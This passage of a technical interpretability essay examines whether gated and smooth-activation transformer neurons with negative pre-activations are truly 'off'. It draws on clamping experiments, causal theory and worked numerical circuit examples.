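Evidence from whole models suggests that the reversal in the "review" example isn't confined to unusual neurons. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) summarises *Weakening neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, 2026), a later version of Gerstner and Schütze's work. *Weakening neurons* classifies gated neurons as strengthening or weakening by the cosine between their input and output weights, after removing the effect of the gate's sign. It compares these cosines with those for mismatched pairs, which combine one neuron's input weights with another's output weights. A strengthening neuron, like the "review" neuron, writes in roughly the direction that its up weights detect, and a weakening neuron writes in roughly the opposite direction. These roughly correspond to the 2025 paper's enrichment and depletion neurons.

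Those names describe what happens when the gate is open. Oh and colleagues look instead at how a neuron's activation responds to a small change in its input. For a SwiGLU neuron, the gradient is

SiLU(g) · w_up + u · SiLU'(g) · w_gate

where SiLU' is the slope of SiLU. The up weights enter with the sign of g, so when the gate is closed, a change along w_up moves the activation the opposite way. Whether a neuron strengthens or weakens a direction can therefore differ between its weights and its behaviour. In the plain GELU models that Oh and colleagues trained, this problem hardly arises, because the average slope is positive for nearly every neuron.

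*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) measures the combined effect of such neurons when an MLP layer partly cancels what the previous layer has just written to the residual stream. It splits the layer's output into four parts according to whether each neuron's gate is open or closed and whether the neuron is strengthening or weakening. In every gated model in the study, strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of the cancellation. The share can exceed 100% because strengthening neurons with open gates reinforce the earlier write, which offsets some of the cancellation.

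If the previous layer writes "review", for example, and this raises the "review" neuron's u by 1 while g stays at -1, the activation changes by -0.27, so the neuron removes a little of what that layer just added. One neuron's effect is small, but thousands of strengthening neurons with closed gates can do this at once. The gates mostly keep their state, since removing the earlier write changed it in only 9% to 13% of neurons.

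In models without gates, including GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, the cancellation came from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. So neurons with closed gates seem to produce the same kind of cancellation in gated models that neurons active by any definition produce in ungated ones. This is better evidence for the general view than neuron 31.9634. But adding up contributions can't show whether the model's predictions depend on the cancellation, and the result concerns large groups of neurons rather than single ones.

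### Splitting a neuron into channels

Four states may still be too few if a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose splitting each of its weight vectors into "vocabulary channels", directions that each correspond to a small set of related tokens. Their method, ROTATE, uses only the model's weights and works as follows:

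1. Multiply a weight vector w by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Search for a rotated version of w whose scores have high kurtosis, which means that a few tokens have extreme scores and most have scores near the average. A penalty keeps the rotated vector close to w.
3. Save the result as a channel, mask the tokens that stood out, and search again.

After 50 rounds, the channels together nearly reproduce the original vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. When they removed one channel from a neuron's gate weights, its activation fell towards zero on texts that matched that channel and stayed about the same on other texts. They also had the model describe a neuron's output vector in words. Removing a channel from that vector cut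 the frequency of the channel's tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised their frequency slightly.

Channels complicate claims about inactivity because the gate function applies to the sum of their contributions. Suppose a neuron's gate weights contain one channel for country names and another for sports. If the first contributes 3 to the gate value on some token and the second contributes -4, then g = -1. The gate is closed, but that doesn't mean the country-name signal was absent. Such mixing might also explain why two of the four combinations for 31.9634 show no pattern.

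Avrahamy and colleagues describe each neuron twice, once for positive activations and once for negative ones. They assume that the gate determines whether the neuron fires and the up value determines the sign. This covers two of the four sign combinations of the gate and up values. When the gate is closed, the activation has the opposite sign to the up value, so a description based on the up weights would be assigned to the wrong sign. They also chose their test texts from those that activate the neuron most strongly, where a closed gate is less likely.

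### How much one neuron can show

Neuron 31.9634 provides little evidence by itself. Gerstner and Schütze picked it in 2025 as an example of a depletion neuron, a class with 243 members among the model's 352,256 neurons. They considered only neurons that promote or suppress a specific set of tokens, and chose the one whose output vector singled out a few tokens most sharply. They acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking, since they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers.

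They also didn't ablate the neuron. The arithmetic shows that it raises the logit of "again" on these tokens before the final normalisation, but not whether this ever changes the model's output. They wrote that, as far as they knew, they were the first to show that negative SiLU values can play a crucial role in how transformers work. Examples and weights can't establish a crucial role, although the neuron is the kind of case that Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to see. An ablation would be easy because no later layer reads the neuron's output. A researcher could clamp its negative gate values, as Kong and colleagues did with other neurons, and see how often "again" stops being the top prediction.

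A defender of the off state can accept everything about neuron 31.9634 and reply that most gated neurons still behave as gates. Other neurons in the 2025 paper fit this description. One that promotes "review" has activations between -2.25 and 13.75, and one that promotes "well" has activations between -3.66 and 18.63. Both activate most strongly when the gate is open and the word fits the text. A SiLU gate also nearly closes when its input is far enough below zero. With g = -10 and u = 10, the activation is about -0.005.

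Avrahamy and colleagues support this reply by describing the gate's activation as "mostly positive". This is plausible if they mean that the positive values are larger, since SiLU's negative outputs are small. If they mean that most values are positive, it conflicts with the Meta team's model described earlier, in which about four fifths of the gate values were at or below zero.

The gate of 31.9634 may also be atypical. Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between how often a neuron's gate is open and the cosine between its up and output weights. This neuron's cosine is -0.85, close to the minimum of -1, and its gate is open on at least two thirds of tokens. Neurons that write in the direction they detect are far more common in the model, and their gates tend to be open less often. A gate that rarely opens looks like a switch, which helps the defender. But it also means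 that more neurons have closed gates, the state to which *Closed Gates Leak* attributes most of the cancellation.

Which view is right depends on how far below zero closed gates usually are and how large the up values are at the same time. If g is typically near -10, the neuron is off for most purposes in the last two combinations in the table. If g is typically near -1, a closed gate passes on about a quarter of the up value with its sign reversed. GLUScope's public data include the average gate value and average activation in each combination for every neuron in OLMo-7B, so researchers could check this for the whole model.

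## Whether language models use the negative range

Kong and colleagues clamped negative pre-activations to zero, which should hardly change what a model does if a negative pre-activation means that a neuron is off. The effect depended on which neurons they clamped. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a random 1% of the neurons in each layer left accuracy on one grammar test almost unchanged, at 84.1% compared with 84.4%. Clamping a different 1%, chosen for their unusual pre-activations, reduced accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

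### How they chose the neurons

Kong and colleagues ran WikiText 2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through each model and recorded every neuron's pre-activation (the gate value g for gated neurons) on each token. They rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured how far the resulting distribution was from a standard normal.

Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average distance values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A neuron whose rescaled values exactly follow a bell curve scores 0, and one whose values are half -1 and half 1 scores about 0.54. The highest-scoring neurons in each layer are called "Wasserstein neurons". In Llama, the top 1% is 143 neurons per layer, or about 4,600 in the whole model.

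A neuron and its mirror image get the same score, and the rescaling discards the position of zero, so Kong and colleagues didn't select neurons for using negative values. They found afterwards that the odd shape of these distributions is mostly on the negative side. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, the example they plot has several separate peaks below zero. In OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, the main peak is also below zero, but the extra structure is in the positive tail. One would expect this if training shapes the negative range only when differences within it can affect later layers.

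Wasserstein neurons also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. Kong and colleagues measured this with what they call a neuron's mapping difficulty. They took random pairs of tokens, divided the distance between the neuron's two pre-activations by the distance between the two input vectors (after rescaling both), and averaged the ratios. In each layer of Llama, they compared the top 1% of neurons by mapping difficulty with the top 1% by Wasserstein distance. Of the neurons on at least one list, 67% to 83% were on both. Clamping gave much the same results when they chose neurons by mapping difficulty instead of Wasserstein distance.

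### The clamping experiment

For the chosen neurons, Kong and colleagues replaced the pre-activation z with

z' = max(z, 0)

just before the nonlinearity, and left the weights and everything else alone. In gated models they did this to g. Since SiLU(0) = 0, a clamped SwiGLU neuron contributes nothing when its gate value is negative, whatever its up value, and works normally when its gate value is positive.

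Clamping 2% of the neurons in each layer, again those with the highest Wasserstein distances, doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on Wikipedia text. Doubling Qwen3 8B's perplexity required clamping 5%. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a far smaller effect.

A drop in grammar scores might just reflect general damage to the model, so as a second control they clamped enough of the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances to raise perplexity as much as clamping the top 1% did. That took about 50% of the neurons in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 20% in Qwen.

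The grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE, consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP covers 13 areas of grammar. TSE covers three: subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "other" rows are averages of the paper's scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

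| Model | Test | Unmodified | Top 1% clamped | Matched control | Random 1% clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Other | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Other | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
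| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Other | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons brings TSE scores close to chance but has relatively little effect on the other benchmarks. In Llama, it raises the average error on those benchmarks by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the matched control. The control leaves grammar intact, and TSE scores rise slightly. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation between syntax and other abilities.

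The pattern is much weaker in Qwen. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowers TSE by 6.2 points, compared with 2.4 in the control, but the losses on the other benchmarks are about the same (2.0 and 1.7 points). BLiMP also falls only modestly in all three models, by 2 to 5 points, so "grammar" here mostly means the few constructions that TSE covers.

The paper's main text lists the size of Llama's matched control as 35% of the neurons, but a figure caption and the description of the other benchmarks list it as 40%. If 35% is the correct match, clamping 40% would do too much general damage and exaggerate the 11-point loss. The discrepancy doesn't weaken the grammar result, because the control left grammar intact even at 40%.

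Kong and colleagues also found that, compared with the matched control, clamping Wasserstein neurons in Llama made determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles harder to predict, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The early layers matter most. Clamping only the first four of Llama's 32 layers raised the error on words like "ever" by 20%, and clamping more layers steadily increased the errors.

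The dependence develops during training. Kong, Ning and Shavit reported in an earlier workshop paper, *Input differentiation via negative computation*, that Wasserstein neurons learn faster and are more common in larger models. In the later paper, the team clamped the same 5% of neurons at successive checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. Clamping harmed the model's grammar more as these neurons' distributions moved further from a bell curve.

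### Neuron 5176 in Pythia 1.4B

Neuron 5176 in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B suggests how this could work. Kong and colleagues sampled 2,000 tokens, formed 1,000 pairs, and picked the ten pairs that the neuron separated most relative to the distance between their inputs. Most of these pairs involved function words. For example, "for" and "the" had fairly similar inputs but very different pre-activations.

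In eight of the ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much further below zero than the other. A researcher who called every negative value "off" would miss this difference. Clamping also removes it, because both values become zero.

GELU reduces the separation, though. Pre-activations of -0.75 and -3 are 2.25 apart, but their GELU outputs, -0.170 and -0.004, are only 0.166 apart. Because of GELU's dip, some pairs of different negative pre-activations even give the same output. Kong and colleagues say an appreciable difference remains for neuron 5176, because GELU maps the very negative values close to zero but not the mildly negative ones.

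The neuron can still be off, but at only some of the negative inputs that would turn off a ReLU neuron. At z = -3, it is off for most purposes, but at z = -0.75, it subtracts 0.17 times its output vector. It could therefore mark one class of function words by being off and another by having a slightly negative activation. It is unclear whether later layers use this difference, because the paper clamps Wasserstein neurons only in groups and never neuron 5176 alone.

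In the same layer, neuron 1168 separates "and" from other tokens, and neuron 4606 separates punctuation. It is hard to tell how much these neurons favour separation within the negative range, because most pre-activations are negative to begin with. In every layer of Pythia 1.4B except the first, both values are negative in at least 30% of the most separated pairs. *Closed Gates Leak* reports that 79% of pre-activations are negative in the layers it measured in the smaller Pythia-160m. If the same were true of Pythia 1.4B, about 62% of random pairs would have two negative values.

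The change during training is better evidence. In the second layer, such pairs are rare at the start and quickly become common, while pairs of positive values stay rare.

In Llama, pairs with one positive and one negative value are the most common. Clamping harms grammar more in layers with more pairs of two negative values, but Kong and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this correlation. Clamping removes differences between two negative values by design, so the correlation may partly reflect the method.

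### Flipping the sign

Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of negative SiLU outputs while keeping their size, so that -0.2, for example, became 0.2. Doing this to the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277 in a model not named in the appendix.

Flipping the sign still breaks the model, even though it largely preserves the amount of activity from these neurons. This rules out one explanation of the clamping result, which is that later layers need only a certain amount of activity from these neurons, regardless of its direction, because every layer normalises its input.

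Kong and colleagues also conclude, correctly, that inverting the negative outputs is more harmful than removing them, but inverting is also a bigger change. Clamping -0.2 to zero moves the output by 0.2, and flipping it to 0.2 moves it by 0.4. If the loss rose with the square of the change, flipping would raise it four times as much as clamping. Clamping 2% roughly doubles perplexity in Llama and Mistral, so flipping would then multiply it by 16, to about 104. The actual figure is more than 20 times that. The square rule is only a rough guide for changes this large, so it's hard to say how much of the excess is due to the sign itself.

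The appendix describes two other tests. In the first, replacing SiLU with a straight line for positive inputs changed very little, as the Meta researchers also found when they trained models that way. In the second, setting the positive outputs of Wasserstein neurons to zero raised perplexity more than setting the negative ones to zero, so the positive range seems to matter more even in these neurons. The paper doesn't report grammar scores for this second test, so we don't know whether grammar depends especially on the negative range of these neurons or on the neurons as a whole.

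### What else could explain the damage

Clamping puts neurons into a combination of states that never occurred in training, and a model can fail under such conditions even if the original values carried no information. The random control partly addresses this problem, since clamping 1% of ordinary neurons is equally unnatural and does almost nothing. But the control matches only the number of clamped neurons. Clamping Wasserstein neurons may change each layer's output more because their contributions below zero are larger. A stricter control would clamp other neurons until the layer's output had changed by the same amount.

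Clamping negative outputs to zero or flipping their sign also shifts the neuron's average output. Suppose that a GELU neuron outputs -0.15 on every token where its pre-activation is negative. These outputs carry no information beyond the sign of the pre-activation, which an output of exactly zero would also indicate. But the rest of the model has adapted to receiving -0.15, so clamping could still do harm, and flipping the sign would shift the average twice as far. A researcher could test for this by replacing each negative output with the neuron's average negative output instead of zero. If the damage disappeared, the depth of the negative values wouldn't matter. Kong and colleagues didn't run this test.

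In gated neurons, clamping also removes the small share of the up value u that passes through when the gate value g is negative, so the lost information about grammar might have been in u. Neuron 5176 can't be used to test this, because Pythia's neurons have no gates. In Llama, one could hold SiLU(g) at its average for negative gate values and let u vary as usual. If grammar recovered, the loss would not have come from removing the differences between negative gate values.

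All three possibilities weaken the conclusion that depth below zero encodes syntax. They do much less to weaken the simpler conclusion that these neurons aren't off when their pre-activations are negative, because a constant output of -0.15 or a leak from the up value is still a contribution.

### Removing the negative range from whole models

*Closed Gates Leak* comes closest to an independent test. It changes every neuron instead of a selected few and reports the effect on the models' loss.

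| Change | Models | Effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Set all negative gate outputs to zero | Ten pretrained gated models | Rises to between 3.9 and 13.3 |
| Set random positive gate outputs of the same total size to zero | The same ten | Rises to between 4.4 and 10.0 |
| Set the half of gate outputs closest to zero to zero | The same ten | Rises by 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Shrink negative gate outputs to zero during further training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.165 higher than with ordinary further training |
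| The same | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.341 higher |
| Train without negative gate outputs from the start | Models with 51 million parameters | No detectable difference |

Llama-2-7B normally has a loss of about 2.0 on this text, so the first two changes leave none of the models usable. Trained models depend on their negative gate outputs as a whole. They also depend on positive outputs of the same total size, so the collapse in the first row doesn't show that negative outputs matter more. But if negative outputs were just a side effect of smoothing, removing them should have done far less harm than removing positive ones.

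The third row supports the opposing view, since 59% to 85% of the outputs removed there were negative and the models kept working. However, these were the smallest negative outputs and made up only 21% to 36% of the total size of all negative outputs. Many closed gates are therefore close enough to zero to ignore, but a minority of them account for most of the negative range's contribution.

The last three rows suggest that a SiLU model's reliance on the negative range is learned, and that a model can also learn to do without most of what the range provides. The smallest models did equally well without a negative range from the start, although a difference of less than about 0.01 would have been too small to detect. The larger models that Meta trained did worse without it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gap was still narrowing when training stopped. Two versions of Llama-2-7B that other teams converted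 to ReLU and retrained for much longer have losses of 2.10 and 2.15, compared with 2.02 for the original, although their training also differed in other ways.

The cancellation that *Closed Gates Leak* traces to closed gates seems quite different from separating function words. The strengthening neurons that produce it make up 53% to 91% of the neurons in the layers measured, and their combined effect isn't specific to particular content. Wasserstein neurons, by contrast, are a small minority, and the damage from clamping them falls on particular words. The same model may use the negative range in both ways.

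### What remains of each view

Treating negative as off is wrong as a general rule for these models, but it is a fair approximation for a neuron chosen at random. Clamping 143 such neurons in every layer of Llama lowered its scores on the grammar tests by at most about a third of a point. However, small effects from ordinary neurons add up. The matched control consisted entirely of the least unusual neurons, and clamping 35% or 40% of them lowered Llama's scores on the other benchmarks by 11 points. A researcher who wants to treat a particular neuron as off below zero can easily check by clamping it.

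These findings are less of a problem for the view that a neuron is off when its contribution is too small to matter, because that view doesn't depend on the sign. A threshold on contributions would count Wasserstein neurons as active if their contributions below zero are large, but would miss them if those contributions are small, even though these neurons matter a great deal for grammar. Kong and colleagues don't report the sizes, so we can't tell which is the case.

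*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives this view some support. Shabalin and Piotrowski propose keeping only the activations with the largest absolute values in a layer, about 50 of them, and treating those neurons as on and all others as off. They approximate a neuron with a large activation as the product of g and u, which is accurate only when the gate is well open. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping just the largest activations gave poor predictions. After they trained a linear correction to the layer's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. So the small activations matter, but a fixed correction can replace much of what they do. Such a correction wouldn't work well for a neuron like 5176 if later layers depend on exactly how negative its activation is.

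For people who define "off" by a reference value, clamping is zero ablation applied only to a neuron's negative outputs. The experiments compare each negative output with zero, so they show that zero is a damaging replacement for Wasserstein neurons but don't show which value would be better. If a neuron usually outputs -0.17, clamping moves it away from its normal state, and it would be odd to call the clamped neuron "off". The test with average negative outputs would be useful here too.

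These results support the signed view most, because reversing only the signs of negative outputs does so much damage. In a gated model, the flip makes a strengthening neuron with a closed gate weakly amplify its input instead of dampening it. If many Wasserstein neurons are of this kind, this reversal would happen in layer after layer, which might explain why the flip is so destructive. *Closed Gates Leak* also cites *Weakening neurons*, which found that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. These results don't show that the four sign combinations are equally important in every neuron, and the experiments didn't include neuron 31.9634.

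## What "because the neuron was off" can still mean

Suppose neuron N's output vector lowers the logit of a token T by 1 for every unit of activation, counting only the direct path. On some prompt, N's pre-activation would be 2 without feature A, which the model has detected earlier in the text. A adds a vector to the residual stream that points against N's input weights, which lowers the pre-activation by 3, to -1. The model outputs T, and a researcher explains this by saying that A switched N off.

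The explanation is a case of double prevention. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) analyses a story with the same form, in which a bodyguard shoots an assassin before the assassin can shoot the victim. The bodyguard causes the victim to survive by preventing the assassin from acting. A ReLU neuron fits this story well, because N either suppresses T or does nothing. With SiLU, a suppressed T can still output a small negative value, which slightly promotes the outcome T would otherwise have prevented.

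### The circuit in numbers

The table shows how A affects N and T for four kinds of neuron. For the gated neuron, A lowers the gate value from 2 to -1 and leaves the up value at 4.

| Neuron | Activation without A | Activation with A | A's effect on T's logit | Part of the effect that is a push from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| GELU | 1.95 | -0.16 | +2.11 | 0.16 |
| SiLU | 1.76 | -0.27 | +2.03 | 0.27 |
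| SwiGLU, u = 4 | 7.05 | -1.08 | +8.12 | 1.08 |

With ReLU, setting N to zero while A is present changes nothing, as an absence claim requires. With SiLU, setting N to zero lowers T's logit by 0.27. So of the 2.03 that A adds to T's logit, 1.76 comes from N not suppressing T, and 0.27 comes from N raising T's logit.

The push is about 13% of the total for both SiLU and SwiGLU, because u multiplies both parts equally. But T's odds against another token depend on the push's absolute size. If N doesn't affect the other token, a push of 0.27 multiplies T's odds against it by 1.3, and a push of 1.08 nearly triples them.

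The SwiGLU row also assumes that A doesn't change the up value, u. If A's vector also moved u from 4 to -4, N's activation would be +1.08, and N would still suppress T with its gate closed, though less strongly than without A.

Stronger suppression can reduce T's gain. If A lowers the pre-activation by 8 instead of 3, to -6, the SiLU neuron's activation is only -0.015 and T gains 1.78 instead of 2.03. T's gain is largest, at 2.04, when the pre-activation is about -1.28. With ReLU, T gains 2 at any negative pre-activation.

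This can mislead a researcher who tests A by weakening it. Halving the stronger A raises the pre-activation from -6 to -2 and changes N's activation from -0.015 to -0.238. T's logit rises by 0.22, which suggests that A was lowering T's logit. But removing A completely lowers the logit by 1.78, which suggests that A was raising it.

### Was N off?

The next table applies the criteria from the four views to N when A is present. "On" means only that N doesn't count as off. The two rows about N's usual value assume N has just two activations, one with A and one without.

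| Criterion for being off | ReLU, z = -1 | SiLU, z = -1 | SwiGLU, g = -1, u = 4 | SiLU, z = -6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative pre-activation or gate value | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Activation of exactly zero | Off | On | On | On |
| Activation within 0.1 of zero | Off | On | On | Off |
| Activation within 0.5 of zero | Off | Off | On | Off |
| At its usual value, if A is present on most tokens | Off | Off | Off | Off |
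| At its usual value, if A is rare | On | On | On | On |
| None: the signed view reports N's effect on T's logit | 0 | +0.27 | +1.08 | +0.015 |

The criteria disagree in every column, even for the ReLU neuron. For the SiLU neuron at z = -1, the answer changes with the threshold, which the researcher chooses. The answers in the two rows about N's usual value depend on how common A is in the text, so they can change even when N and this prompt stay the same.

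If N's output vector has length 1, a threshold on its contribution gives the same result as a threshold on its activation. Top-k and CETT require the activations of the other neurons in the layer. The last row follows Gerstner and Schütze, whose definition of a gated neuron's contribution has no cut-off between on and off.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that N was off may mean any of three things:

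- N was not strongly on.
- N contributed nothing.
- N's exact value made no difference to the output.

For a ReLU neuron at z = -1, all three are true if "exact value" means how far the pre-activation is below zero. For the SiLU neuron, it is clearly true that N was not strongly on, since its activation was -0.27 instead of 1.76, but false that N contributed nothing. Whether its exact value mattered depends on how far T was ahead of its closest rival. The next table assumes N doesn't affect that rival.

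| T's lead with a SiLU neuron | T's lead with the SwiGLU neuron | If N is set to 0 | If N has its value without A | What T needed from N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.27 | Under 1.08 | T loses | T loses | The push |
| 0.27 to 2.03 | 1.08 to 8.12 | T wins | T loses | No strong suppression |
| Over 2.03 | Over 8.12 | T wins | T wins | Nothing |

"The model produced T because N was off" is a reasonable summary of the middle row. The model would not have produced T if N had been as active as it is without A, but it would still have produced T if N had had any other negative pre-activation.

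In the top row, the same explanation is wrong. If T leads by 0.2 with the SiLU neuron at z = -1, T would lose at z = -6, where the neuron's push almost disappears. This can't happen with a ReLU neuron, which never pushes T up.

A neuron can also contribute nothing even though its exact value matters. At z = 0, the SiLU neuron N has an activation of zero. But if T leads by only 0.1, raising z to 0.3 would raise N's activation to 0.17, and T would lose.

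People may disagree about whether the push of 0.27 helped cause T in the middle row, where T would have won anyway. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, discusses a similar case in which Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison, Jane gives him half a lethal dose, and Bob dies. Under some theories, Jane was not a cause, because Julie's dose was enough. Yet most people would hesitate to say this if Jane had given 99% of a lethal dose, and no percentage is the obvious point at which she becomes a cause. Dyrkolbotn therefore suggests treating anything that makes a causal contribution as a cause.

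By that standard, N was one of the causes of T, even though removing its contribution wouldn't have changed the output. Choosing a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5 for "off" raises the same problem of where to draw the line. Stating the size of a neuron's contribution avoids this problem.

### Why a null ablation result doesn't show that N was off

If setting N to zero changes nothing, N may still have been on. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains that ablating one component at a time can miss real causes. In overdetermination, two causes are each enough to produce the effect, so removing one makes no difference, as when lightning and a match could each start the same forest fire. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, but a backup would have produced it if that cause had been absent.

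Mueller counts "backup" attention heads in language models as cases of preemption, because they take over when researchers ablate other heads. Suppose N had a similar backup neuron. On a prompt without A, N is at 1.76 and strongly suppresses T. When a researcher sets N to zero, the backup starts suppressing T by about the same amount, so T's logit hardly moves. Someone who concluded from this that N was off would be wrong.

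Redundant inhibitors cause a similar problem. Suppose two features, A1 and A2, each lower N's pre-activation by 3, together taking it from 2 to -4. Removing either one raises it only to -1.

| Removed | Pre-activation | Change in T's logit, ReLU | Change in T's logit, SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 | -1 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Both | 2 | -2 | -1.83 |

With ReLU, ablating one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. With SiLU, it would suggest that each slightly lowers T's logit, although together they raise it by 1.83.

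Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable share. The inhibiting effects of A1 and A2 also add up in the pre-activation, but their separate shares can be hard to measure in the neuron's output, because ReLU sets every negative value to zero and SiLU is nearly flat over most of the negative range.

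Estimates based on slopes can miss the effect even when there is only one inhibitor. To save computation, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates an effect by multiplying the change in a component by the slope of the output with respect to it. The ReLU neuron's slope at z = -1 is zero, so the estimated effect of removing A is zero, while the real effect is -2. For SiLU, the slope is 0.072 and the estimate is -0.22, about a ninth of the real effect.

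It's also possible for A to cause B and B to cause C without A causing C. In an example that Mueller takes from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, one bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink, and a second then adds poison as part of their plan. Many people deny that the antidote saved the victim, because the only threat came from the same plan.

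Feature A could be like the boulder. Suppose that N's pre-activation z is -1 without A, and that A raises it by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another. Blocking only the second path would raise z to 2 and lower T's logit by 2.03. Removing A entirely would leave both z and T's logit unchanged. So although A's inhibition kept N from firing, it would be false to say that the model produced T because of A.

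### Testing the circuit

Mueller recommends two kinds of intervention: ablating components that are active and injecting high activations into components that are not. An absence claim needs the second kind, with a value that N would have had. In this circuit, that is its activation without A. For the SiLU neuron, the test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record N's activation (-0.27) and T's logit.
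2. Remove A and record N's activation again (1.76).
3. Restore A but hold N at 1.76. T's logit should fall by 2.03.
4. With A still present, set N to 0. T's logit should fall by 0.27.

The third step measures how much higher T's logit was because N didn't fire, and the fourth measures how much of that difference came from pushing the logit up. If removing A lowers T's logit by more than 2.03, A also raises it in other ways. To define what removing A means, the researcher also has to choose a reference value for A.

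The test also needs a prompt on which something excites N. Suppose N's pre-activation would have been -1 without A, and A lowers it to -4. A ReLU neuron outputs zero in both cases, so A's inhibition has no effect and N is off because nothing excited it. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes this asymmetry between inhibition and excitation in ReLU vision networks. It studies inhibition using images that contain both features that excite a unit and features that inhibit it.

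### Claims that survive

Two kinds of claim about N remain valid for smooth and gated neurons. A contrastive claim includes both N's actual value and the value it is compared with. A bounded claim specifies how much N was still contributing. The table shows four common claims restated for the SiLU neuron, assuming that T leads by 1.

| Loose claim | Restated claim |
|---|---|
| N was off. | N's activation was -0.27, which raised T's logit by 0.27. |
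| The model produced T because N was off. | The model produced T because N's activation was -0.27 rather than 1.76, its value without A. |
| A switched N off. | A lowered N's pre-activation from 2 to -1, which raised T's logit by 2.03. |
| N played no part. | Setting N to zero lowers T's logit by 0.27, and T still wins. |

The restated claims are longer, but other researchers can check them by running the model. They also hold under any criterion for "off".

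If a researcher knows only that N's pre-activation was negative, they can still say that a plain neuron raised T's logit by at most 0.28 under SiLU or 0.17 under GELU, because the negative tail goes no lower. To bound the effect of a gated neuron, they also have to report the up value, which affects both the size and the direction of N's effect.

These limits cover only the direct path, and clamping experiments by Kong and colleagues suggest that small groups of neurons have important effects in the negative range.

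Small effects also add up. Ten SiLU neurons like N, all at z = -1, would together raise T's logit by 2.7, which is more than any one of them lowers it at z = 2. A researcher who wrote that T won because ten suppressors were off would be leaving out this large increase in T's logit.

### Features with an exact zero

Another remedy is to explain the output with units whose activations can be exactly zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates the activation vector at one point in a model as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features. On any token, most features have a weight of exactly zero. Transcoders use similar features to approximate an MLP layer. Mueller writes that researchers don't generally consider zero ablation principled, but makes an exception for units whose default is zero, such as SAE features.

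If N were a transcoder feature with a ReLU, A would lower its weight from 2 to 0, so the feature would contribute nothing. Many transcoders use JumpReLU instead, which returns zero for any input below a threshold and leaves higher inputs unchanged. With either function, the small push towards T disappears.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a real circuit of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for well-known people and other known entities suppress the model's "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the known-entity features correspond to A and the "can't answer" features to N. To explain why the model makes up an answer in a particular case, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

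Knowing that a feature is exactly zero doesn't tell us whether its absence matters. The researchers' transcoders for this model have up to 30 million features, and nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Their attribution graphs show how features influence each other and the output on one prompt, but by default include only active features. To find the relevant absences, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features that were active on at least one of the two. The resulting claim is again contrastive, because the second prompt supplies the reference value. They also suggest looking for inactive features that would become active after a single ablation.

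### Whose zero it is

These exact zeros belong to the SAE or transcoder, which only approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model with the output of their largest transcoder. On test prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

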